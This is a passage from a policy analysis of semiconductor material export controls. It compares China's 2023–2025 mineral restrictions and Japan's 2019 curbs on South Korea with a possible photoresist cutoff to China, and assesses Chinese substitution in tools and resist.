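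Enforcement was also slow, since the penalty came more than three years after the last attempted shipment. Such a delay would do less lasting harm with photoresist than with tools, because a fab uses up an illegal delivery of resist within months, while an implanter can run for many years after a fine.

### China's controls on gallium, germanium and antimony

China's own export controls are a test of how well a government can restrict materials. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and for antimony in September 2024. In December 2024 it banned exports of all three to the United States, including through other countries. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) compared average monthly exports before and after the licence rules, using Chinese customs data up to October 2025.

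| Product | Change in China's worldwide exports |
|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | −66% |
| Gallium, worked metal | −4% |
| Germanium, worked metal | −60% |
| Antimony oxides | −80% |
| Antimony, raw metal | −94% |

China's recorded exports of gallium and germanium to the United States fell to zero as soon as the licence rule took effect, more than a year before the official ban. European prices peaked at 365% above their level before China announced its controls for gallium, and 400% above it for germanium. Antimony peaked at 437% above its January 2023 price, but part of that rise came before the controls.

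American buyers still obtained the minerals. In July 2025, US imports of all three were on course to match or exceed their level before the ban, at higher prices, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation. The United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in nearly the whole of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony and each has only one smelter, but both had become leading destinations for Chinese antimony.

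Thai Unipet, a subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals, accounted for much of this trade. It shipped at least 3,366 tonnes of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas company that had previously imported most of its antimony from Youngsun itself. Transshipment is likely but unproven, because the shipping records do not give the origin of the raw material.

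Gallium moved in smaller lots. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters he got about 200 kg a month from China. Buying agents collected the metal from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country, labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. Parker wanted 500 kg a month but said larger shipments risked attracting attention. The 7 nm line in the earlier example would need roughly 800 kg of resist a month, so a smuggler would have to move more than Parker thought safe.

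China then tightened enforcement with an anti-smuggling campaign that began in May 2025. Serious offenders can go to prison for more than five years. Recorded exports of antimony oxides fell to nearly zero in May. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, by Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole, reports that exports of raw gallium in 2025 were 94% below their 2024 level and had not recovered by spring 2026. Gallium prices outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, while prices inside China held steady.

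American gallium imports still rose in 2025, but smuggling may explain little of the increase. Most of the metal came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which recycle gallium from chipmaking waste. Powers-Riggs and colleagues therefore think this metal was probably recovered from scrap.

In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, China suspended its ban on exports to the United States. It has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Officials could still restrict sales through the 2023 licence requirement, which remains in force. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but had received none for American customers.

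China thus made the minerals scarce and expensive abroad but did not stop American buyers from getting them. Although China produces over 90% of the world's gallium and germanium, it needed almost two years and a police campaign to get its strictest results.

### Why minerals are an imperfect guide to photoresist

Gallium is an element, so a buyer can melt it down, purify it and use it without knowing who produced it. It also keeps for years, and recyclers can recover it from waste. Photoresist is harder to smuggle because it does not keep for years, a trader cannot turn one company's resist into another's, and a fab cannot recover it after use. A ban on advanced resist would therefore probably leak less than China's ban on gallium.

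China's results for different forms of gallium support the same conclusion. Exports of worked gallium barely fell, while exports of raw metal collapsed. One explanation Wachtmeister offers is that China has more control over the end use of more processed products. AXT's wafers are a better comparison for photoresist than raw gallium is, because the company sells them to particular chipmakers, and Chinese officials were able to approve or refuse permits by destination.

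Other differences make a photoresist ban seem harder to enforce. China was restricting exports from its own territory, where it could investigate producers, agents and shipping companies. Japan could investigate its resist makers but could not track a bottle that a distributor resold in a third country. Although mineral smugglers had to break Chinese law, their American buyers broke no American law, and Chinese fabs that bought smuggled resist would likewise break no Chinese law.

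China's mineral controls also had a simpler goal than a US control on resist for advanced Chinese fabs would have. China tried to keep a material out of the United States entirely. The US control would have to allow resist into China for some factories while keeping it from others nearby.

### What detected cases leave out

The best-documented diversions to Chinese fabs involve tools, but this does not show that chemicals are harder to divert. Japanese companies can usually sell ArF resist to SMIC legally, so there is little reason to smuggle it. Investigators also find more diversions when companies keep good records. Applied Materials had emails, checklists and shipping papers, but a trader who labels gallium as art supplies is unlikely to keep similar records.

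The 56 violations in that case don't show the rate of evasion either, because calculating it would require knowing how many illegal shipments investigators missed. A rise in the number of cases could mean more smuggling or better policing.

Trade statistics can reveal some diversion without a prosecution, as the antimony figures for Thailand and Mexico did. But they don't capture mislabeled goods, and Parker's gallium presumably entered the Chinese figures as another product. Prices provide a second check. If gallium were easy to smuggle in bulk, traders would buy it cheaply in China and sell it abroad until the two prices moved closer together. The gap was still very wide in April 2026, so smugglers were probably moving little gallium relative to foreign demand. Photoresist has no comparable public price because makers tailor it to each customer, so a government would have to rely more on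 makers' reports.

### Which materials governments could control

Export controls on a material are easier to enforce when few companies make it, when it has few other uses, and when the supplier has to know the customer. The main chipmaking materials seem to fall into three groups by these criteria.

| Type of control | Materials | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List-based | EUV resist, mask blanks and pellicles; ArF immersion resist if governments accept a ban on the whole grade | Few makers, and officials can identify the product without knowing which fab will use it |
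| End-user | ArF immersion resist for advanced fabs only, KrF resist, specialised slurries and cleaning chemicals, 300 mm silicon wafers | Both older and advanced fabs use them, but suppliers know many of their customers |
| Close to unenforceable | Sulphuric acid, common solvents, nitrogen, argon and similar bulk products | Many producers, many other uses and no link to a particular fab |

ArF immersion resist appears twice because its place depends on what the control is meant to achieve. A list-based control would be fairly easy to police, but it would also stop fabs that make 28 nm chips. A control limited to advanced fabs would spare them, but it would rely on Chinese buyers not to pass bottles or wafers to neighbouring fabs. Suppliers could make cheating harder by comparing each fab's orders with its output, and governments could require suppliers to report unusual increases.

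Within the end-user group, silicon wafers would be among the hardest to police. All advanced chips start on 300 mm wafers, but so do most chips at 90 nm and below, as McGuire notes. Blank wafers also keep far longer than resist and need less adjustment for each customer, so one fab could easily sell them to another. Specialised slurries are probably harder to divert, since a supplier often develops them with the fab.

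Governments control hydrogen fluoride because of its use in chemical weapons, so even a bulk chemical can go on a control list. Officials can refuse a suspicious buyer. But fabs are ordinary commercial buyers, and refusing them would achieve little if they could get hydrogen fluoride from Chinese producers or from countries outside the controls. This problem is greater for sulphuric acid and nitrogen, which other industries buy in far larger quantities than fabs do.

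## Supply interruptions as tests of a materials cutoff

No government has cut off a large chipmaking country from photoresist for long. The closest case is Japan's 2019 licensing requirement for exports of three materials to South Korea. It delayed some shipments and cost Japan most of its hydrogen fluoride sales there, but its photoresist sales recovered within a year. Two reported episodes in China are weaker evidence, because the claim that a 2021 shortfall cut SMIC's efficiency by 20% has no traceable source, and the tightening of photoresist supply reported since November 2025 remains unconfirmed.

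### The Japanese restrictions of July 2019

In late 2018, South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work in the 1940s. Japan objected that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. On 1 July 2019, it announced tighter controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride, and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, and fluorinated polyimide is a plastic used in chips and display panels. Japan cited security concerns about how South Korea handled these goods, but the press widely saw the controls as retaliation for the ruling.

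According to Baker McKenzie's *International Trade & Commerce* (2019), Japanese exporters had been able to cover many shipments to South Korea with one bulk licence, but from 4 July they needed individual licences for the three materials and related technology. They also had to apply to METI's head office instead of a regional one.

CISTEC's *Opinion on the Republic of Korea's Draft* pointed out that the requirement applied only to products already on the control list, which for photoresist mainly meant EUV resist. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, estimated that the restricted grades made up less than 1% by quantity of customs category 3707.90, which includes photoresist. South Korean fabs could still buy ArF and KrF resist, so the episode did not test a cutoff of the grades that matter most to China.

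Japan did approve exports, though slowly at first. By the end of August it had allowed two shipments of photoresist and one of hydrogen fluoride gas, according to Korea Post's *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea* (2019). High-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride took longer, with Morita Chemical resuming shipments on 8 January 2020, after six months, according to Kwon's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. Photoresist makers got better treatment in December 2019, when METI let them apply for bulk licences covering three years of supplies, according to Shilov's *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (2019).

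Japan dropped the remaining restrictions in 2023, when relations improved. Accounts differ on whether this happened in March or June, but the measure lasted nearly four years either way.

### What happened to Korean imports

Younghoon Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, compared Korean imports from Japan before and after the announcement. In the table, 100 is the average monthly import value from January 2018 to June 2019.

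| Material | July 2019 | July–December 2019 | July 2019–December 2020 | Japan's share of Korean imports, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 192 | 99 | 110 | 93.6% → 93.8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 109 | 85 | 83 | 44.6% → 39.9% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 17 | 8 | 12 | 42.8% → 10.9% |

The photoresist shares leave out imports from Belgium, for reasons explained below.

Korean companies nearly doubled their purchases of Japanese photoresist in the month of the announcement. Imports then fell by 66% and stayed low for about six months while the companies used up their stocks, then returned to the old level after a year. Quantities followed almost the same pattern as values. Since Japan had restricted only a tiny part of the trade by quantity, most of the extra resist was probably of unrestricted grades, bought in case Japan went further. In August 2019, Taipei Times reported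 that Korean companies had also asked Japanese suppliers to bring forward deliveries of silicon wafers and polishing slurries, which the measure did not cover.

South Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan collapsed at once and did not recover. Makioka and Zhang estimated that these shipments were 96.8% lower in the third quarter of 2019 than they would otherwise have been, and they still found a large effect in 2021. They found no significant change for photoresist or polyimide.

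Kim argues that when a control is threatened, the risk of a refusal encourages buyers to stockpile, while paperwork and delays encourage them to look for another supplier. Kim's model of these two responses reproduced the different results for the three materials, even when Kim assumed that all three were equally easy to replace. The most important factor was how much Korea had bought from Japan to begin with. Companies stockpiled when Japan supplied nearly everything and switched when they already had other suppliers.

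The comparison between materials is not entirely fair, because Japan treated them differently. Japanese officials examined applications for hydrogen fluoride more strictly because of its link to chemical weapons, while photoresist makers got bulk licences back within six months. Korean fabs therefore had less reason to replace Japanese resist, and their continued purchases do not prove that it was irreplaceable.

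### What Korea replaced and what it rerouted

Belgium's share of Korean photoresist imports rose by about seven percentage points after the announcement, while Japan's fell by about as much. Makioka and Zhang estimate that imports from Belgium in the third quarter of 2019 were worth more than ten times what they would otherwise have been, mostly because the price per kilogram rose. In 2018, Korea had paid an average of $5.52 per kilogram for Belgian products in this category, compared with $150 for Japanese ones. It now appeared to be buying EUV resist from Belgium, at several thousand dollars per kilogram.

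The new supplier was RMQC, a joint venture between Japan's JSR and the Belgian research centre Imec. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth of resist from it. Makioka and Zhang describe this as a successful substitution, but Kim disagrees, because a Japanese company co-owned the supplier and Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Kim's reading seems better for judging Korea's dependence on Japan. Samsung avoided the licence requirement, but it did not find a maker of EUV resist outside the Japanese industry. The rise in Japanese exports suggests that some of the resist, or its ingredients, came from Japan.

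Samsung's purchase also seems to conflict with the claim that high-end photoresist keeps for only three to six months. RMQC may have delivered it in batches, or fresh resist may last longer when stored well. Either way, a large customer secured more than half a year's supply during a dispute.

For hydrogen fluoride, the replacement was at least partly real. Kim's figures imply that Korea's total imports roughly halved. If Korea spent 100 a month on imported hydrogen fluoride before the dispute, about 43 of that went to Japan. Afterwards Japan received about 5 a month, which was 10.9% of the new total, so the total had fallen to about 47. Imports from China also fell, by roughly 35%, even though China's share rose by 20 percentage points. Korean fabs kept running, so Korean producers probably made up much of the difference.

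However, Makioka and Zhang found that Korea's total imports changed little compared with those of other products. Kim used a narrower customs code than they did, which may better reflect what chip fabs buy, but the disagreement leaves the size of the Korean contribution uncertain.

Some of the apparent switching may also have been rerouting. Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan jumped after July 2019. An earlier version of the same study, Makioka and Zhang (2023), found that Japan's exports to the United States rose as well. Customs data cannot show whether Japanese hydrogen fluoride passed through the United States on its way to Korea, or whether American producers sold to Korea while Japanese suppliers took over some of their American customers.

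### How Korean producers caught up so quickly

Within a year, Soulbrain and Ram Technology had begun to supply Korean-made hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan had fallen from $5.29 million a month to $680,000, according to Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game*. Soulbrain had a head start because it already supplied Samsung and SK Hynix with hydrogen fluoride and was building a plant meant to match Japanese purity when Japan acted. The company expected to finish it by the end of September 2019, and a senior executive said the government had sped up the paperwork.

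*Disrupting Supply Chains*, a study of the dispute, reports that the South Korean government also raised its budget for materials and components from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won (about $2.3 billion) in 2020. The government offered another 2.5 trillion won in loans for investments in foreign companies with the necessary technology. According to the study, these efforts helped Soulbrain make hydrogen fluoride that was 99.9999999999% pure.

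Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied listed Korean companies that could make the restricted materials. These companies invested in plant and equipment, which raised their capacity and then their sales, but they did not increase their research spending. The subsidies improved profits but had no detectable effect on research. Korea's quick success therefore came from making more of what its companies already knew how to make, so it is weak evidence of how long it takes to develop a material from scratch.

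Photoresist required more development. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo said in 2019 that a new resist can take up to two years to develop. Samsung was already buying resist for less demanding patterns from Korea's Dongjin Semichem, but only three Japanese companies could supply EUV resist. Digital Today reports that Dongjin is still developing EUV resist, and that EUV mask blanks from Korea's SNS Tech have reached the evaluation stage at Samsung. Korea has localized more general-purpose materials since 2019, but its dependence on Japan has tended to rise again with each new generation of chips.

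### The cost to both sides

A year after the announcement, Asia Economy reported no major damage to Korean companies. Makioka and Zhang found that Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but memory demand was weak at the time, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

Makioka and Zhang also estimate that Korean imports of chipmaking tools fell by 98.6% from the Netherlands and 97.4% from Germany in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that Korean companies may have put off buying machines because they were unsure of getting the chemicals to run them. That would fit the idea that a materials cutoff also stops a fab from expanding. But quarterly figures swing widely because fabs buy few machines at a time and each is very expensive. The drop was also brief, and the memory slump gave Korean companies another reason to delay purchases.

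Japanese hydrogen fluoride producers' losses lasted longer. Stella Chemifa's shipments for chips and displays fell 26% in the year to March 2020 and stayed near that level for the next six months, according to Asia Economy's summary of a Nikkei report. Shipments of photoresist and polyimide did not fall, which Nikkei attributed to quick export permits. In August 2019, an employee of a Japanese materials supplier told reporters that the curbs would "hit us like a body blow". Japanese suppliers also said their government had not warned them.

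METI therefore knew, three years before the United States asked for help with China, that a licence requirement could make Japanese chemical companies lose a foreign market even if officials kept approving exports. This is some evidence that Japan hesitated to restrict materials because it feared buyers would switch to substitutes. But no Japanese official has made that connection in a published statement, and the photoresist makers kept their sales through the same episode.

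### The 2021 shortfall and the 20% claim

The second episode is often cited but poorly documented. In December 2025, TrendForce, summarising a *Commercial Times* article, wrote that a pause in deliveries by Shin-Etsu Chemical in 2021 had reportedly cut SMIC's efficiency by around 20%.

Asia Times gives a fuller version, quoting a columnist from Zhejiang province with the pen name Kong Yiji. According to Kong, Shin-Etsu cited production constraints and stopped delivering photoresist to China, and SMIC's efficiency dropped by 20%. Chinese fabs then ran out of stock, and the memory maker YMTC had to delay deliveries to phone and car companies.

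Neither version cites a company filing, an official or a news report from 2021. Neither defines "efficiency", which could mean the number of wafers SMIC processed, the share of chips that worked or the use of its machines. Nor does either give the grade of photoresist, the month in which deliveries stopped, how long the pause lasted or whether SMIC found another supplier. A loss of a fifth of output at China's largest contract chipmaker should have been visible in its quarterly results, but nobody who repeats the claim cites them.

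Shin-Etsu may well have run short of photoresist in 2021. A supplier with too little capacity has to ration its customers, and small or new ones are likely to suffer first. But the 20% figure is not a usable estimate of a cutoff's effects. Even if it were accurate, a brief shortage at one supplier would be a poor guide to a long ban covering all suppliers.

### Rumours of a squeeze since November 2025

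The most recent reports began during the dispute over Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. Around 18 November 2025, claims spread on Chinese social media that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped shipping photoresist to China. Asia Times noted that none of the three was likely to be responsible. Canon and Nikon make lithography machines, and Mitsubishi Chemical makes an ingredient that it sells to photoresist producers.

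Asia Times suspected stock speculators. Between 19 and 24 November, shares in Anhui Guofeng New Materials rose by 46.5%, those in Red Avenue New Materials by 14.1% and those in Jiangsu Nata by 11.1%. Investors expected all three to gain from a shortage of Japanese resist. *Chinese chip suppliers soar after reports of Japanese curbs*, a Bloomberg story carried by Air Freight News, describes a similar case, in which unverified WeChat posts about an unnamed Japanese supplier helped raise a Chinese photoresist company's shares by 20%. The price rises show that somebody had a motive to invent such stories, but they do not prove that the stories were invented.

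The *Commercial Times* reported, more plausibly, that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused ArF shipments to certain Chinese fabs. But its industry sources said Shin-Etsu had limited capacity for KrF resist and had restricted supplies to smaller Chinese fabs, which could have started the talk of a ban. This closely resembles the story about 2021, so people may have been repeating reports of an old shortage as well as describing a new one.

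Some outlets then left out the doubts. Asia Economy's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* treated the halt as settled among industry insiders and cited Asia Times, whose article on the rumours called them unverified. Asia Economy also took the mention of Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical as a sign that the measure was real, though that mention was one of the better reasons to doubt it.

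In January 2026, after China banned certain dual-use exports to Japan, investors again speculated about Japanese curbs on photoresist. Sources at SMIC and Huahong, two large Chinese contract chipmakers, said there was no ban, according to China Daily's *China unfazed by Japan's possible bans*. Yi Rongkun, who runs the Chinese materials company Hengkun, had not heard of any customer having production problems as a result.

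These denials come from a state newspaper, and Chinese companies had reason to appear calm during a dispute with Japan. Still, the denials fit the other evidence. A Chinese columnist warned in November that some fabs could shut down completely within a month if the disruption continued. Two months later, nobody had named a fab that had shut down completely.

### The claimed 95% fall in imports

On 22 June 2026, an article on the Chinese website NetEase made the most specific claim so far. According to Asia Times's summary, the article said that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had stopped accepting new Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resist and reduced orders for KrF. It also said that China's photoresist imports from Japan had fallen by about 95%, from 2,200 tons a year earlier to 111.3 tons in the first quarter of 2026, and that imports of high-end resist had been zero in the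 second quarter. Neither the Japanese government nor any of the four companies confirmed a coordinated halt, and some Chinese commentators dismissed the story as fake.

The claim about the second quarter is suspect because the article appeared eight days before the quarter ended, when customs offices could not yet have published complete figures. The comparison for the first quarter is unclear. If the 2,200 tons were imports for the whole of 2025, the right comparison would be a quarterly average of 550 tons, and the fall would be 80%.

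Chinese import data and Japanese export data for category 3707.90 would be the obvious way to check the claim. If imports from Japan had fallen by 95%, both countries' figures should show it, unless the resist was arriving through a third country, as in the Belgian case. Asia Times gives no customs table, so the 111.3-ton figure remains unverified.

Even complete customs figures would give only a rough answer, because the category includes chemicals other than photoresist. Makioka and Zhang note that Japan's more detailed export statistics report just one subcategory within it. A large fall in the total would be alarming, but a halt in ArF resist alone could go unnoticed because cheaper products in the category ship in greater quantities. The price per kilogram would be more revealing, as it was for Belgium in 2019.

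Japan's total exports to China are too large to reveal whether photoresist sales stopped. They rose by 15% in the first ten months of 2026 to ¥17.7 trillion, according to Xinhua's *Japan's imports from China set to hit record high in 2026* (2026). If photoresist sales to China are worth about $1 billion a year, the rough estimate used earlier, they make up less than 1% of that trade.

The accounts of a leading supplier, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, are more informative. Its *Business Results* (2026) reports that sales of photoresist for making circuits on wafers rose by about 30% in the first half of 2026, when the company had supposedly stopped taking Chinese orders for its best products. Sales of EUV and ArF resist, which the company reports together, grew, as did sales of KrF resist. The company raised its forecast for the year on 30 July.

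Tokyo Ohka Kogyo does not report Chinese photoresist sales separately, so strong demand for AI chips elsewhere could have hidden a loss of sales in China. The company's sales of this photoresist rose from about ¥40 billion in the first half of 2025 to about ¥53 billion a year later. For a rough calculation, suppose that China normally buys a fifth of it, spread evenly over the year, and that these purchases fell by 95% in the first quarter of 2026 and then returned to normal. Sales to all other customers would have had to grow by about 50% to produce the reported total, and by more if the halt had continued into the second quarter. A weaker yen would account for only a small part of that growth.

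In its half-year filing, the company also told Japanese regulators on 7 August that no new business risks had arisen and that the known ones had not changed materially. It would probably have reported a change if it had just lost most of its photoresist trade with China. This evidence covers only one of the four suppliers, but it makes an industry-wide collapse unlikely.

### Shortages and government measures

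Chinese fabs may still have had trouble getting some resist in 2026, for reasons unrelated to Japanese policy. The Iran war disrupted supplies of naphtha, an oil product that chemical companies use to make two photoresist solvents. TrendForce reports that Japan gets more than 40% of its naphtha from the Middle East, and that the shortage also threatened the supply of materials to Samsung and SK Hynix. A Japanese supplier short of solvents might put off new orders, and a Chinese customer could easily mistake that for a political decision.

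But the shortage cannot easily explain a 95% fall in the first quarter, because the war began only at the end of February. In mid-March, Japan's industry minister said that imports from other regions and domestic refining could cover about four months of naphtha demand, according to Huanqiu. The chemical industry was less confident, but it was worried about the months ahead.

As of November 2026, Japan had published no measure restricting exports of ArF or KrF photoresist to China. METI could have privately asked companies to delay shipments, which would leave no legal text, but it acted openly against South Korea in 2019. China also did not mention a photoresist cutoff when it explained its own 2026 trade measures against Japan. It was accusing Japan of hostile behaviour, so it would have had little reason to keep quiet about a cutoff.

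### How far the Korean case applies to China

This leaves South Korea in 2019 as the only well-documented test. Some differences between that case and a cutoff of supplies to China suggest that China would be hurt more than South Korea was, while others suggest it would be hurt less.

South Korea could expect its delays to end, because it and Japan are both democracies allied with the United States and their governments had reasons to repair relations. A Korean fab could usually get its Japanese material after waiting a few months, but a Chinese fab facing a lasting ban could not. The absence of serious damage in Korea is therefore weak evidence of how much production China would lose. The photoresist results are especially weak evidence because Japan never restricted the ArF and KrF grades on which most Korean production depended.

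The same difference affects how quickly companies develop substitutes. Korean companies had little reason to develop a costly alternative to Japanese EUV resist while they could still buy the original. Chinese companies under a ban could not buy it, and their government would probably spend whatever it took to replace it. He Hui, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Omdia, told China Daily that a Japanese cutoff would speed up China's efforts, just as the 2019 restrictions had increased local production in Korea. That inference is reasonable based on hydrogen fluoride but less convincing for photoresist, where Korea's experience mainly shows that a country can rely on Japan for years after a supply scare.

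Kim's model suggests the same divide between materials. Japan supplies nearly all of China's ArF resist, as it did Korea's photoresist, so Chinese fabs would first respond to a credible threat by stockpiling. They could switch more easily to other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride and similar chemicals, so if Japan controlled those, the main effect would be that its producers lose sales.

South Korea also turned to other countries, buying hydrogen fluoride from Taiwan and the United States and EUV resist from Belgium. China would have fewer such options if the allies acted together, but a ban by Japan alone would leave some open. He Hui named South Korea as a possible source of photoresist for China. Japanese companies also have plants abroad, including the JSR venture in Belgium that supplied Samsung. Japan could restrict the ingredients and technology it sends to such plants, but it might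 need the host governments' help to stop them from selling finished resist to China.

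## Industry data: whether controls speed Chinese substitution

Chinese suppliers have made far more progress in tools, which the allies restricted, than in advanced photoresist, which they did not. That fits the claim that controls speed substitution, but much of the progress in tools began before October 2022 or involved machines that Chinese fabs could still import. Chinese fabs are also helping domestic photoresist makers, even though no government has announced a cutoff. Continued sales may therefore delay the replacement of foreign photoresist without preventing it.

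### The case for leaving materials on sale

A fab has little reason to try an unproven domestic product while it can buy a good foreign one, because a bad batch of photoresist can ruin wafers worth far more than the money saved. The domestic supplier therefore gets few orders and learns little about how its product performs on a production line. If a ban removes the foreign product, the fab has to use the domestic one or stop making the chip. The supplier then gains revenue, a place to test its product and a customer with a strong reason to help improve it.

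American toolmakers made a version of this argument before 2022. *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, published in the newsletter semiliterate, summarises their comments to the US government. They warned that if the United States imposed controls alone, China would subsidise its own toolmakers and Chinese fabs would avoid American suppliers. The companies had sales to protect, but their argument could still be right.

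The argument seems especially strong for photoresist because established suppliers have years of data from their customers' production lines, as Newspim's *포토레지스트 '동정신소재' 없으면 'CXMT'도 없다* (2026) explains. If Japanese resist stays on sale, Chinese resist makers may struggle to get that experience, and the allies keep leverage for a future crisis. None of the official statements described earlier gives this as a reason for sparing photoresist.

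### Chinese tools since 2021

The table shows the research firm MIR's estimates of the share of Chinese spending on tools that goes to Chinese toolmakers, as reported in Xinzhixun's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). Front-end tools make circuits on the wafer, and back-end tools test and package the chips.

| Type of tool | Chinese share by value, 2021 | Chinese share by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
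| All front-end tools | 10% | 21% |
| Etching | 10% | 37% |
| Cleaning | 23% | 30% |
| Back-end tools | 19% | 36% |

The Chinese share of back-end tools also nearly doubled, although the allies aimed their controls mainly at front-end tools. The Chinese share of lithography tools, which the allies restricted most tightly, is still very low. China's progress in each type of tool therefore does not match how strictly that type is controlled.

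Estimates of the Chinese share of all tools vary widely. For 2023, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by Gregory Allen, puts it at 9.6% of spending and cites an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein. For 2025, ETNews's *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (2026) cites the Chinese research firm JW Insights, which puts it at 23% of spending on new tools and 35% of the tools installed in fabs.

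Both JW Insights figures could be right, because Chinese toolmakers sell cheaper machines. If the figures cover the same purchases, the average Chinese tool costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. The value share is more useful for judging dependence, since a fab can use many simple Chinese machines and still need a few expensive foreign ones.

The 35% figure is also ambiguous. It more likely covers tools installed during 2025 than all the tools already in fabs, which is how ETNews describes it. The figure was 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). If fabs had increased their stock of tools by a fifth in 2025, about 85% of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the share of all tools from 25% to 35%.

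TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) attributes the same two percentages to the China Semiconductor Industry Association, so its figures may come from the same data and should not count as a second estimate. The official target for 2025 was 30%.

In *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, Hsiao (2026) found that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9–49.1% in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) reports that dozens of Chinese companies now make similar products for the same process steps.

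Claims about lithography need more caution. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main lithography company, says that over 90% of the key components in its front-end machines are Chinese and that the machines are moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage doesn't measure how many fabs use the machines. Fuller (2023) noted that no SMEE machine had reached mass production despite years of reports about a breakthrough. SMEE's immersion machine for 28 nm chips has since reached customer verification, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026).

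### Gains before October 2022

Chinese toolmakers supplied 8.5% of the deposition tools that Chinese foundries bought in 2020 and 25% in the first ten months of 2022, according to Fuller. The American tool controls took effect only in October 2022.

Fuller's figures for individual companies show that Chinese tools did best in fabs that make older chips, which the October rules did not target. YMTC, then China's most advanced maker of NAND memory, bought about 21% of its etching tools from three Chinese suppliers in 2021. Huahong, a foundry that mostly makes older chips, bought about 38% of its etching tools from two Chinese suppliers in the first ten months of 2022. At GTA, a state-controlled foundry with still older technology, the Chinese share was about 87%.

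These fabs could still buy foreign tools, so a ban cannot explain their choices. But the United States had already put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List, and other Chinese companies could see they might be next. Fuller writes that Chinese toolmakers gained share in older production quite quickly after those first sanctions.

### Photoresist and other materials

The gap between domestic supply and demand is much wider in photoresist. Newspim cites a Chinese estimate of the 2024 market for photoresist for chip wafers. The estimates of the Chinese share come from several sources published in 2025 and 2026, most of which do not give the year of their data.

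| Grade | Chinese market in 2024 (million yuan) | Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 578 | 20% to over 30% |
| KrF | 2,484 | Under 1% to about 5% |
| Dry ArF | 443 | Under 1% |
| ArF immersion | 1,012 | Under 1% |

The brokerage Founder Securities, in *光刻材料全链条国产提速* (2026), gives shares of 20–25% in g-line and i-line resist, about 3% in KrF and under 1% in ArF, citing a Chinese materials association. 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026) puts g-line and i-line above 30% but gives the same figure for ArF. For KrF, TrendForce cited an estimate of below 1% in March 2026, while the *Commercial Times* figure given earlier was about 5%.

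TrendForce has also reported a Chinese share of around 10% for photoresist overall in 2024, with a target of 40% by 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the figures for each grade, since even the highest estimates in the table would give Chinese suppliers only about 7% of total spending on these grades. The 10% may measure volume, which gives more weight to cheap resist, or include resist for displays and packaging.

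TrendForce reports that Red Avenue, a Chinese photoresist maker, holds over 40% of the domestic KrF market. If all Chinese makers together supply about 3% of demand, that figure must be Red Avenue's share among Chinese suppliers only, and its share of the whole market would be a little over 1%.

None of these sources gives a consistent series from 2022 onwards, so the figures show continued dependence but not how fast it is changing. Chinese ArF makers may have multiplied their sales from almost nothing and still have a share below 1%.

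Qualification looks like a harder problem for ArF suppliers than factory capacity, which is probably not what holds them back. Nata Opto-electronic Material says it can make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year. That is roughly enough for two and a half fabs like the one in the earlier enforcement example, which used 1,700 litres a month, if the fabs could use Nata's product on every layer. Founder Securities also notes that China still imports most of the raw materials for photoresist, so a resist made in China may still depend on foreign suppliers.

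Photoresist is also one of the hardest materials to replace. Rough Chinese industry estimates suggest that domestic suppliers provide over 40% of China's speciality gases and about 30% of its polishing slurry, but only 10–15% of its 300 mm silicon wafers. Chinese fabs could import most of these products freely, so the differences in domestic share probably reflect technical difficulty more than export controls.

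### The fall in Japanese toolmakers' sales

Japan's five largest toolmakers sold ¥1.47 trillion ($9.1 billion) of equipment to China in the year to March 2026, and their combined sales there fell for the first time. Reports give both 10% and 12% for the size of the fall. TrendForce, for example, uses 10% in its headline and 12% beside the sales total.

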